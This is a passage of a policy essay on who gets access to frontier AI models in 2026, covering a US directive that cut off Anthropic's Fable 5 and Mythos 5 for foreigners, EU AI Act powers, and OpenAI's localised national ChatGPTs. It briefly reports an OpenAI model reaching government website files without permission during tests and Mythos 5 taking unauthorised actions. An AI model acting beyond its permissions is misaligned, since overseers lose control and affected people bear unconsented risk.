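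In late May Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep it secure, Agence Europe reported. On 2 June Anthropic announced wider access that would have added 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. For about ten days it looked as though foreign defenders would get the model a couple of months after American defenders did.

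### The June directive

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern behind it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company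 Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working.

The concern turned out to be a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the finding was minor and that weaker models already available could do the same things. The government has not published its own assessment, so outsiders must rely mostly on the company's account of how serious the flaw was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that government testers examined the safeguards before and after a repair and agreed that they were extremely strong. This is also the company's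 account, though lying about a regulator's findings would be risky.

The European Commission responded on 14 June that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). The British government lobbied for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, and officials indicated that any relaxation would probably apply worldwide (City AM, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). Britain had some reason to feel aggrieved, since its officials had helped to test Fable's safeguards and its users lost the model three days after it came out. A government spokesman told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been among a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

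The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met in France that month and discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access, but settled nothing. On 25 June, while Europeans were still barred from Fable 5, the EU announced that it had signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to protect the supply chains for chips and AI. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), refers to coordination among trusted allies.

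The next day the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of American organisations, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July with a new filter against the reported technique. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. His department kept the power to withdraw access again.

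Foreign partners waited much longer for Mythos 5. ENISA received it in September, more than three months after the first offer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

### British testers and the November declaration

AISI didn't get access to Mythos 5.1 either. Anthropic released it on 1 September, and it was the first Anthropic model that the institute had not tested before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said AISI still had early access to other leading models. AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

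An explanation came later that month, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The better-sourced accounts describe a request, though some later ones describe an order. Anthropic may have seen little difference, since it had received a compulsory version of the request in June.

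The block lasted a few weeks at most after it became public. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed it, and the next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said publicly that AISI would be able to test the most powerful models before release. Trump's spokespeople did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about the change, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Narayan cautioned that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported in *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

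On 15 November, the United States and nine other members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration. The others were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The EU, which had joined Pax Silica in June, did not sign. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) carries the full text. The declaration recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but only in its opening lines. The rest is about protecting sensitive technology from theft and hostile buyers, and protecting the ports, power supplies and networks that the AI industry needs. The declaration would not have stopped the June directive, though it sets up working groups, one of them on adopting AI in important sectors, which could in time discuss access.

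China's foreign ministry objected to the declaration, saying that AI should benefit all humanity and that countries should not form closed groups around it, VOA reported. This position serves China's interests because it is outside the group, but a hospital in Kenya could make the same argument more credibly.

### What the EU can demand by law

The EU's AI Act also gives the European Commission's AI Office legal powers over developers of general-purpose models, meaning those that can do many different tasks. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

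Article 91 lets the Office require a developer to hand over documents and other information showing whether it complies. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for a false answer. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model if that information isn't enough, or if it wants to investigate risks on a European scale. The Office may bring in independent experts and require access through the developer's API or by deeper technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

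The Office used Article 91 before the month was out. One set of requests asked about safety, security and outside evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. (Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August.)

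The AI Office has to give reasons, and a developer can challenge a fine in court. The power covers the French company Mistral as much as Anthropic, so the EU makes the same claims on its own companies as on American ones. By contrast, a British minister asking the White House for a favour could rely only on Britain's good relations with Washington and the developers, and Britain lost its access without any explanation at the time.

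Even so, Britain tested Mythos in April, while ENISA had to wait until September. RUSI observes that developers hesitate to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. That seems natural, since a regulator may later use what it finds against the company. Developers can more easily trust a tester without legal powers, but that tester's access depends on continued trust, and in this case it was the White House that lost trust.

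The EU's powers are also narrower than its spokespeople have implied. According to LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in May that once enforcement began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed". But the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market. Fable 5 is on that market, but Mythos 5.1 arguably isn't, because it is available only to selected American organisations. That would put it beyond the Act's reach. The Office could reply that Fable and Mythos have been versions of one underlying model, so it cannot properly judge one without the other. No court has ruled on this.

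Article 92 is also meant for finding out whether a model is safe and lawful, whereas ENISA and the European banks wanted to use Mythos to search their own systems for flaws. The Act gives them no right to a model for that purpose. When ENISA did get Mythos 5, the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not mention a legal demand.

As a last resort, the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the market. Regnier reminded developers of this power on 11 September, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The power is a serious threat to a company that wants European customers, but it would not deter an American government that wants to keep a model away from Europeans, because a recall would have the same effect. If Washington forbade a developer to share a model that Brussels had demanded, the developer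 would have to break US or EU law or stop selling in Europe.

### The claims of states without leading laboratories

In April, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, spoke of working with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada in a field dominated by the United States and China (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). These countries have money and skilled engineers but no frontier AI lab. They have made three arguments for access to American models, which support different conclusions.

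One argument for giving allied governments access is that their countries bear the risks. A criminal with a capable model can attack a bank in Frankfurt as easily as one in Chicago. Glasswing gave American banks a head start, but this helped German banks only if the repairs reached them. Germany's central bank warned in April that European governments needed to ask for Mythos to protect their financial institutions. Sometimes the danger comes from the developers. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had got into files on a government website without permission during tests. Australians had no say in those tests and had not agreed to the risk.

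This claim rests on more than need, because people who impose a risk on others owe them something for it. Australia could reasonably demand a prompt warning, help with repairs, and compensation, but it isn't necessarily owed a copy of the model. The claim to use the model itself is strongest for software that only one country or institution uses, because nobody abroad is likely to look for its flaws. In October Narayan said that two British government pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses, and it is hard to imagine an American company volunteering to search Whitehall's systems.

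Some evidence also suggests that companies could manage without Mythos. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament in May that companies were already repairing their systems successfully with less sophisticated models, and that he did not expect a "doomsday". His remarks weaken the case for immediate access, but they are weaker evidence that companies could go without access permanently, because attackers' tools improve too.

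Another argument for access is that these states regulate the products. A government that must decide whether Fable 5 is safe for its residents can't do so properly from the developer's own test results. Because this claim rests on the government's public function, it supports access for testing but not for ordinary use. The claim doesn't depend on having passed a law. If it did, any country could gain a claim to any model by passing one, and Britain, which relies on voluntary testing, would have none.

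Foreign testing can help Americans too. AISI has published findings about Mythos 5 taking actions that nobody had authorised, while De Mooy reported that the American testing centre had orders to stop publishing its assessments. Denying AISI access to a new model therefore deprives Americans, as well as Britons, of one of the few public sources of information about it. That is a good reason to give AISI access, whether or not Britain deserves it.

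The third argument is that middle powers deserve access because they supply markets and parts. Dutch machines help make the most advanced chips, South Korean factories make much of the memory used with them, and customers all over the world pay for subscriptions. These contributions come closer to a basis for deserving access than the earlier arguments do, but the American companies have already paid for the parts. A Korean chipmaker that sold its memory at the market price has no further claim on the models that run on it, and the Korean government has even less of one.

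The argument is stronger when partners have made sacrifices without compensation. Governments in Pax Silica pledge to keep sensitive technology from hostile buyers, which can mean telling their own companies to turn down sales. If they give up business to protect an American lead, they can fairly expect a share of what they are protecting, or at least some notice before they lose it. Omran Sharaf, a United Arab Emirates official, told Axios that trusted partners should help design controls rather than have them "imposed". But Pax Silica is not binding, a criticism Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. If the United States gives nothing back, a partner that has made a real sacrifice has only a moral complaint.

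Basing access on contribution also leaves out the countries with the greatest need. Malawi makes no chipmaking machines, its market is tiny, and no developer worries about its regulator. It can fully use only one of the three arguments, the one about risk. A middle power that bases its case on its chips and customers is asking to join the favoured group, and has no particular reason to help Malawi join too.

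For now the middle powers are hedging. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety on the day the controls ended, and AISI has a partnership with its Australian equivalent. Several governments are paying for models of their own. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) announces a white paper arguing that the United States has now shown it can withdraw a model by decree, and that Britain should rethink its use of foreign models in critical infrastructure. A hospital or power company that builds its defences around Fable 5 has a new weakness if the US government can have the model switched off within hours by sending a letter.

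### The American reply

American officials have two answers, the first of which concerns security. Every additional organisation with a model like Mythos is another place where somebody could steal or misuse it, and American agencies can't inspect ENISA's offices as they can an American bank's. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models and secure American systems before sharing them with partners. If a government believed a model could break into its own networks, it would be negligent not to review the model first.

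This is a good argument for a delay of a few weeks and for strict conditions on how a foreign agency stores or uses the model. It is a weaker justification for the treatment of AISI, whose staff had already handled earlier versions of Mythos and helped test Fable's safeguards. Nobody has publicly accused AISI of a leak. If the aim was to secure American systems first, British testing would have interfered only if AISI was likely to lose the model or use it against the United States, and neither seems likely enough to justify giving up its help.

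The other answer is ownership. Asked why the United States should go first, the same official said, "Because they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Trump's version sounds more like a claim that the United States deserves to go first. He told Axios that the country was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way as a place for entrepreneurs.

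But the companies belong to their shareholders, and the US government does not own Fable 5. Anthropic had decided to sell it to foreigners and had offered Mythos to ENISA. If ownership settled who could have a model, the directive would have been wrong to overrule Anthropic. Trump's argument has the same weakness. If success in building models earns anyone a reward, the reward belongs to the people who built them, and some of them were foreign employees whom the directive locked out.

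The government has jurisdiction, the legal power to give orders to companies on its territory. That explains how it could issue the directive but does not settle whether it should have. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that this should happen under a statute, through a transparent and fair process, and that the June letter was neither transparent nor fair.

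The United States has also created a problem for itself. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge of Pax Silica, wants American systems to become the global default, and has complained in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that America's opponents use dependency "as a leash". Those remarks may have reminded foreign customers of what happened in June. Because the United States wants the world to rely on its models, it has a selfish reason to make sudden withdrawals rare.

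### Nationality as a test of danger

The directive based access on citizenship. It would have let an American fraudster in Miami keep using Fable 5 but stopped a Canadian in San Francisco who was working on the model's safety. The rule deserves a proper defence even though this result looks absurd, because governments often use crude rules when finer ones are too hard to administer.

Supporters of the cutoff could argue that nationality is a rough guide to risk. A foreign intelligence service can pressure its country's citizens through their families at home. An American who misuses a model is easier to arrest. American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's homeland, and companies that make missile parts already work under this rule.

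Those ordinary rules, though, generally distinguish between countries, so a British engineer faces fewer restrictions than a Chinese one, and they don't count permanent residents as foreign. The June directive, as Anthropic described it, covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. It also applied to a product that anybody with a payment card could use. A hostile agency could have reached Fable 5 through a borrowed American account, but the nurse in Lisbon who used it to draft letters had no such workaround.

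It is hard to see how a flaw in the model's safeguards could be dangerous only in foreign hands. If the flaw was serious, American criminals could have exploited it too, and the right response was to withdraw the model from everyone until Anthropic fixed it. If the flaw was minor, it didn't justify withdrawing the model from anyone. The eventual remedy was a better filter, which works the same way regardless of the user's nationality.

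The directive also does badly on the test Dworkin applied to DeFunis, because there were less harmful ways to achieve roughly the same gain. On the public evidence, withdrawing Fable temporarily for all users, or repairing it quickly while it stayed on sale, would have met the stated concern. The government may have known something it hasn't published. But it lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had added a filter, which suggests that foreigners as such were not the problem.

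The controls on Mythos 5 are easier to defend. The model has fewer safeguards, so its safety depends more on who uses it, and a government could reasonably want to check each organisation before it gets access. But that is a reason for individual checks, which ENISA would have passed or failed based on its own security.

### Favouring compatriots

Nationality might matter even where there is no danger, because perhaps a government should look after its own people first. Most people believe something like this about their own government, and would think it odd if Portugal's health ministry spent its budget wherever in the world the need was greatest.

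The British political philosopher David Miller gives the best-known defence of favouring compatriots. In *On Nationality* (1995) he argues that nations are ethical communities, whose members owe each other more than they owe outsiders. He thinks this duty comes directly from the relationship, as parents' duty to their children does, so compatriots needn't justify it by showing that it produces the most welfare. Miller also holds that a nation must not violate foreigners' basic rights for its own benefit, but that the main responsibility for protecting those rights lies with the foreigners' own countries.

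Robert Goodin, another political philosopher, points out in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) that states often treat their own citizens worse than foreigners. A government can conscript its citizens and send them into combat, for example, but it can't do that to tourists. So compatriots can't be special just because we owe them more of everything. Goodin argues that we have the same general duties to everyone and divide up the work. Everyone on a crowded beach has a duty to save a drowning swimmer, but they would get in each other's way if they all dived in, so the town appoints a lifeguard. In his view, states are responsible for their own populations in the same way, and this doesn't mean that their citizens matter more than foreigners.

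Miller replies that somebody who cared equally about everyone would hardly make rich countries responsible for the rich and poor countries responsible for the poor. Goodin can accept this and say that the assignment is therefore a bad one, and that rich countries must help poor ones carry out their share. Miller thinks this answer loses what people value in nationality. Their disagreement has practical consequences for frontier models because the ability to build them is even more unevenly spread than money.

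A Brazilian engineer who worked for Anthropic in San Francisco and helped to train Fable 5 would have had to stop using it under the directive, while her American colleagues could in principle carry on. Miller's argument doesn't justify this merely because she isn't a member of the American nation. It supports giving compatriots more of some benefit, and Americans would have gained nothing from her exclusion unless she was a danger to them. She would also have been paying American taxes and obeying American laws, and people who share in a country's institutions have claims to fair treatment there even if they aren't citizens. A defender of Miller could let the United States reserve votes, and perhaps some government jobs, for citizens and still find no reason to take away a model she helped to train.

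Goodin's view gives her at least as much. For most everyday purposes, the state a person lives in is the one that protects her. Brazil can't inspect her workplace or hear her case if her employer mistreats her, so the United States is responsible for protecting her too. If it singles her out because of where she was born, without evidence about her, it is failing at a job nobody else can do.

The case of a hospital abroad is harder, and the two philosophers disagree about it. Suppose a hospital in Portugal runs on old software and wants to use Mythos 5 to search that software for flaws. Miller would say that the Portuguese government is mainly responsible for the hospital's patients. On his view, if Anthropic had enough computing power for only one more hospital, the American government could ask it to choose one in Nebraska, and American taxpayers would not have to buy the Portuguese hospital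 a subscription.

But in June the United States stopped a company that was willing to help. Miller's permission to put compatriots first covers declining to help much better than it covers stopping someone else from helping. To justify holding Anthropic back, the government needs to show that the hospital's access would endanger somebody, which is a security argument. Loyalty can strengthen that argument by letting the government count a risk to Americans somewhat more heavily than an equal risk to the Portuguese, but the government still needs evidence that there is a risk.

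On Goodin's view, the United States owes the hospital more. Portugal is responsible for protecting the hospital, but needs the tools to do so. If the only good models are in the United States, and it won't share them, the division of labour between states no longer protects the people it exists to protect. The United States must then either give Portugal access or do part of the work itself, for instance by finding flaws in the software Portuguese hospitals use and sharing the fixes. Portugal's claim to the model rests on its patients' safety, and would lapse if they were equally safe without it.

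An American official could accept Goodin's whole theory and still refuse to share Mythos. He could argue that every new holder makes theft more likely, and that keeping the model away from thieves also protects Portuguese patients. That could well be true of an agency with poor security. It would then be a reason to send the agency the repairs but not the model, and it would apply just as much to a hospital in Nebraska with equally poor security.

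## OpenAI's offer of localised ChatGPT to governments

A country with access to an American model is still using one made mainly for people elsewhere. Some states have responded by paying for their own models. As an alternative, OpenAI offers to adapt ChatGPT for individual countries.

### What governments get and what they give

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025 as part of Stargate, its project with Oracle and SoftBank to build data centres in the United States (OpenAI, 2025). The programme offered governments help building a data centre in their own country, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their citizens' language and culture, and a jointly financed fund for local start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate, and therefore in what OpenAI called "continued US-led AI leadership".

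Eleven countries had signed up by January 2026, on very different terms, according to Reuters' *With 'OpenAI for Countries', ChatGPT maker seeks to increase global AI use* (2026). Estonia took ChatGPT Edu, an edition for schools and universities. In Norway and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), OpenAI was working with other companies on data centres and would be the centres' first customer. Chile, which joined in November, signed a non-binding memorandum about training civil servants and helping start-ups. The memorandum specifies no investment, according to Constantin's *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (2026). By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* mentions the UAE's commitment to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, but that commitment predates the deal and covers far more than AI.

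George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs the programme. In OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), he argues that some countries use three times as much of ChatGPT's advanced reasoning per person as others, and that those left behind may struggle to catch up. This argument appeals to countries' need, but it comes from the company selling the product, and heavy use of ChatGPT doesn't show that a country benefits from it.

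The US government is involved throughout. In a statement on security, OpenAI lists keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America as one of the programme's three guiding principles and says it consults the officials in charge of export controls. It also credits a Commerce Department export programme with supporting the Chilean deal. Partners aren't guaranteed access to the next frontier model, because OpenAI reviews the risks of each new model before deploying it and warns that some may be unsuitable for certain settings. A data centre in Norway can keep Norwegian data in the country, but OpenAI still decides who can use the model.

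### What a country may change

OpenAI published its rules on localisation in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026). A country can change the model's language, accent and tone, and have it follow local law and draw on local material such as a school curriculum. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI's consumer product, localisation may not change the substance or balance of the facts. For example, a Hungarian ChatGPT could be more formal than the American one, but it should give the same account of the 1956 uprising.

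OpenAI says it will not allow any version of its models, including those made for governments, to enable terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, to manipulate people, or to erode their participation in civic life.

Where local law forbids some content, OpenAI promises to notify ChatGPT users in each affected reply. The notice should state the type of information removed and the reason, but not the information itself. OpenAI also promises to mark any added information.

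OpenAI's limits on localisation have a wide exception for law. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority, with "guidelines" at the bottom. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) ruled out any localisation that overrides a principle above that level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". A government that dislikes ChatGPT's treatment of a subject therefore can't simply ask for a different balance, but it may get much the same result by banning one side of the argument.

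The promises about notices and balance also cover only the products that OpenAI sells directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages organisations with their own ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles but doesn't require it. A ministry with a version for its staff is such an organisation, and so is a school system with one for its students. The strictest rules thus protect people who use the ordinary ChatGPT, and a government that commissions its own version has more freedom. (OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five broad values in October 2026.)

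### The Estonian schools

Estonia's programme, AI Leap, is the best documented of the national versions. The education ministry and private companies split the pilot year's €4 million budget equally, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study for public servants. All 154 of the country's upper secondary schools took part, with about 20,000 students in two grades and 4,900 teachers. Teachers had access to paid versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini from August 2025. Students got access only in late January 2026, after parliament changed the law to allow AI applications in formal teaching.

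The students' app, ITI, runs on ChatGPT Edu but behaves quite differently. If a student asks for an essay about the Greek gods, ordinary ChatGPT writes one, while ITI asks what the essay is for and whether she is short of time. Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for a good tutor, such as prompting students to explain their reasoning and catch their own mistakes. The developers keep testing the app against these criteria. ITI replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

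GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* describes how the Estonian Language Institute helped improve the underlying models' Estonian. The programme has also pressed its suppliers to direct students in danger to Estonia's emergency number and local youth services, because telling them to call 911 would be useless. A new law treats students' chats as private correspondence, so teachers can't read them without consent. Estonia's adaptations mostly concerned teaching method, language, safety and privacy, and none required the model to take an Estonian side on a contested moral or political question.

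Students have been lukewarm. About 12,500 opened accounts in the first year, and between 4,000 and 5,700 used the app each month in the spring, Ivo Visak wrote in *Enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru*. He runs the foundation behind the programme, so he had no reason to play down its success. Users gave the app 3.07 out of 5, and their most common complaint was that it asked too many questions. A journalist from the public broadcaster describes the same experience in ERR News' *Students say our model is annoying but full of potential*. When the journalist asked for the pseudonyms of the novelist Eduard Vilde, the app asked why anyone would want them.

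In November about 3,200 students used ITI each week, one in six licence holders, even though the programme had expanded to more grades and to vocational schools. Some said they preferred ordinary ChatGPT because it answers faster, according to ERR's *TI-Hüpe otsib kahe miljoni euro eest koolide AI-rakenduse edasiarendajat*.

These figures don't show whether ITI works, because students can dislike a tutor that helps them learn. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI to find out, and results are due around the end of 2026. Visak wrote in August that the data so far gave no grounds for claiming that the app had improved learning.

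Estonia can also change suppliers. Its contract with OpenAI ends in February 2027, and the foundation has invited bids to take over, according to ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform*. It will pay at most €2 million over 18 months to cover at least 20,000 students and 10,000 teachers. That budget, about €67 per account, is tiny compared with the cost of training a model. The tender partly addresses Willemson's concerns in *Tehisaru ja hariduse vastamata küsimused* that the state had kept its OpenAI contract secret and might be repeating a mistake of the 1990s, when Microsoft sold schools cheap licences. Willemson thinks Estonia now depends on Microsoft as a result. An open competition makes similar dependence on OpenAI less likely, although a new supplier can't undo habits that students have already formed.

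### The version for the United Arab Emirates

Much less is known about the Emirati version, and most of it comes from Albergotti (2026), *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, on a fine-tuned ChatGPT that would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. OpenAI officials said it was for the government's use. A single anonymous source who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's, but OpenAI may never have agreed to this.

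The public in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT, which would show a notice whenever Emirati law blocked an answer. Albergotti describes a hypothetical country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asked about gay rights might get a message that the request breaks the law.

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the government's national security adviser. MGX, an investment firm that G42 backs, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI would therefore be policing a customer with close ties to one of its investors.

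The deal also fits poorly with OpenAI's stated principles. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries to spread "democratic AI", and in a later statement on national security work it wrote that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, not regimes unaccountable to their people, but Emiratis do not elect their rulers. OpenAI could reply that an office chatbot isn't national security work, and that if it refused, the UAE would turn to an open-weight model with no limits. This reply is partly convincing, since the UAE has spent years developing Arabic models, but the same reasoning would justify almost any sale to almost any customer.

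### Language, law and values

A government that orders a localised ChatGPT may want better service in its language, compliance with its laws, or answers that reflect local values. One contract can cover all three, which makes it easy to defend the whole package by pointing to its most attractive part.

Better language support usually serves the people who speak the language, even if a ministry pays for it. The ministry's claim to better Estonian rests on those speakers' needs, and good Estonian in the ordinary ChatGPT would satisfy it while also helping Estonian speakers in Toronto.

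But the choice of language can also serve the state. Estonia has a large Russian-speaking minority, and a student from a Russian-speaking home might understand a physics problem better if ITI explained it in Russian. The state has reasons to want her to study in Estonian, including her own job prospects. If it has ITI teach her in Estonian, it is buying a language policy as well as a service, and it can't assume that she wants both.

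Legal compliance is different because a government doesn't need to buy it. OpenAI and its competitors have to obey Estonian law in Estonia with or without a contract. Who benefits depends on the law. Estonia's rule on private chats protects students from their schools, but a ban on discussing gay rights serves only the state, not the users who ask about them.

The customer is hardest to identify when a model is tuned to local values. If the aim is to give people answers that suit their own beliefs, the direct way is to let them tell the model what they believe. A national setting gives devout people and atheists the same starting point, and in the UAE, where most residents are foreigners, it isn't clear whose values count as local. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it values human autonomy and doesn't want to judge morality on a very broad scale. Those are good reasons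 to let users, rather than their governments, make such choices.

### Defaults in public services

There is still a good case for letting an elected government set some defaults, because an assistant used in a public service can't avoid having them. An assistant on a tax office's website has to explain the rules as the tax office applies them, and a school's assistant has to follow some idea of what education is for. If the government doesn't choose these defaults, they are left to the developer, whom voters can't remove.

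Margit Sutrop, a philosopher at the University of Tartu, makes this argument about Estonia. She led an independent study of AI Leap's risks, commissioned by the programme's own foundation. One of the 12 risks in TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* is "value drift", in which an app controlled by a foreign provider passes on values that conflict with the Estonian state's. Sutrop writes in *AI Leap requires technological courage and educational wisdom* that this can happen without malice, through the examples a model keeps choosing and the way it frames problems. She wants the important choices to be settled by a democratic and transparent process rather than by a foreign company's default settings. She doesn't want the state to program a single moral doctrine into the model, since disagreement about values is normal in a democracy.

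Her argument is strongest where the state already speaks on its own behalf or is already responsible for the person. A benefits clerk explains the ministry's policy, and people don't mistake that for a neutral opinion. Schools already make 16-year-olds do things they find annoying, and ITI's questions are another example. But a ministry would be patronising a 50-year-old if it treated her the same way when she asked about her pension.

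The objection is much stronger when the assistant is for general use by adults. People ask chatbots whether to join a strike, how to talk to a gay son, and which party's tax plan makes sense. If the government has tuned the answers, they receive values the government picked. Elections don't remove the problem, because voters can only judge a government fairly if they form some of their opinions outside its influence. A governing party that tilted the national assistant even slightly before each election would weaken the process that gave it the authority to set defaults. Voters on the losing side could also say, as Dworkin might, that the state was treating their convictions as mistakes to correct.

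Defenders of a national assistant can point out that many democracies fund public broadcasters, which also convey values, and few people regard that as indoctrination. But the better broadcasters have editors whom ministers can't easily sack, and their audiences can change the channel. A national assistant would need similar protection, which means that someone other than the minister would control its defaults and other models would be freely available.

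### Whether fixed limits and notices are enough

OpenAI's notices address part of the objection. Someone who is told that the law has blocked an answer about gay rights knows that something is missing and whom to blame, and she may be able to look elsewhere. If the information were removed silently, she would think she had the whole answer. But a notice doesn't give her the information or make the law any fairer to her.

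Notices also work only for changes that OpenAI can identify, such as a missing or added paragraph. The drift that worries Sutrop is in emphasis and choice of examples, so there may be no particular sentence to label. OpenAI's rule on the balance of facts should prevent the cruder kinds of drift. But a model can report all the facts about divorce and still sound disapproving, and OpenAI lets countries change the tone.

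The rules are weakest for the versions that governments commission. OpenAI encourages organisations to provide notices but does not require them, so an Emirati civil servant may get none. OpenAI responds that anyone can open the ordinary ChatGPT instead. That option protects a person at home with a phone, provided she knows that the two versions differ. It does much less for an employee who has to use the ministry's version at work, or for someone whose benefit claim depends on the answer a clerk gets from that version.

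OpenAI decides how to interpret the limits that cover every version. It might decide that its ban on manipulation rules out a chatbot that promotes a monarchy's political line, or it might regard that as ordinary government communication. Outsiders can't tell which if the contract is secret and only officials can use the model. Governments could publish the instructions and training criteria for their versions, and let independent researchers ask the national and global models the same questions. Publishing would be easy for a government with tutoring criteria like Estonia's, but hard for one that had instructed its model to favour a ruling family.

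## Publicly funded language models in Singapore, Switzerland and Latin America

A government that doesn't want OpenAI to decide how its national assistant works can fund its own language model. Singapore, Switzerland and a group of Latin American countries led by Chile have each done so. They wanted models that better served languages and places the big developers had neglected, and that nobody abroad could switch off. None of them expected to beat ChatGPT.

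### Who built the models, and from what

AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network). The model launched in 2023 with S$70 million in funding, according to Reuters' *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026). AI Singapore trained its earliest models from scratch but now mostly adapts foreign open-weight ones. Version 4.8, released in September 2026, is based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and comes in sizes of 30 billion and 120 billion parameters.

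AI Singapore's technical report, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), describes how the team continued training the finished Nvidia models on new text, using 150 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the smaller model and 33.5 billion for the larger. Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese had the most weight in the training mixture. Khmer, Lao and Thai appeared mainly in sentences paired with English translations. The team left Filipino for a later stage, in which the models trained by answering questions while a much larger Nvidia model scored each token of their answers.

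Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. They trained it from scratch and released it in September 2025 in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. About 40 per cent of its training data is in languages other than English, compared with an estimated 10 per cent for current models generally, according to Swissinfo's *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr*. The data covers more than 1,800 languages, including Romansh and several kinds of Swiss German. The cost is hard to state in francs because much of it is time on a public supercomputer.

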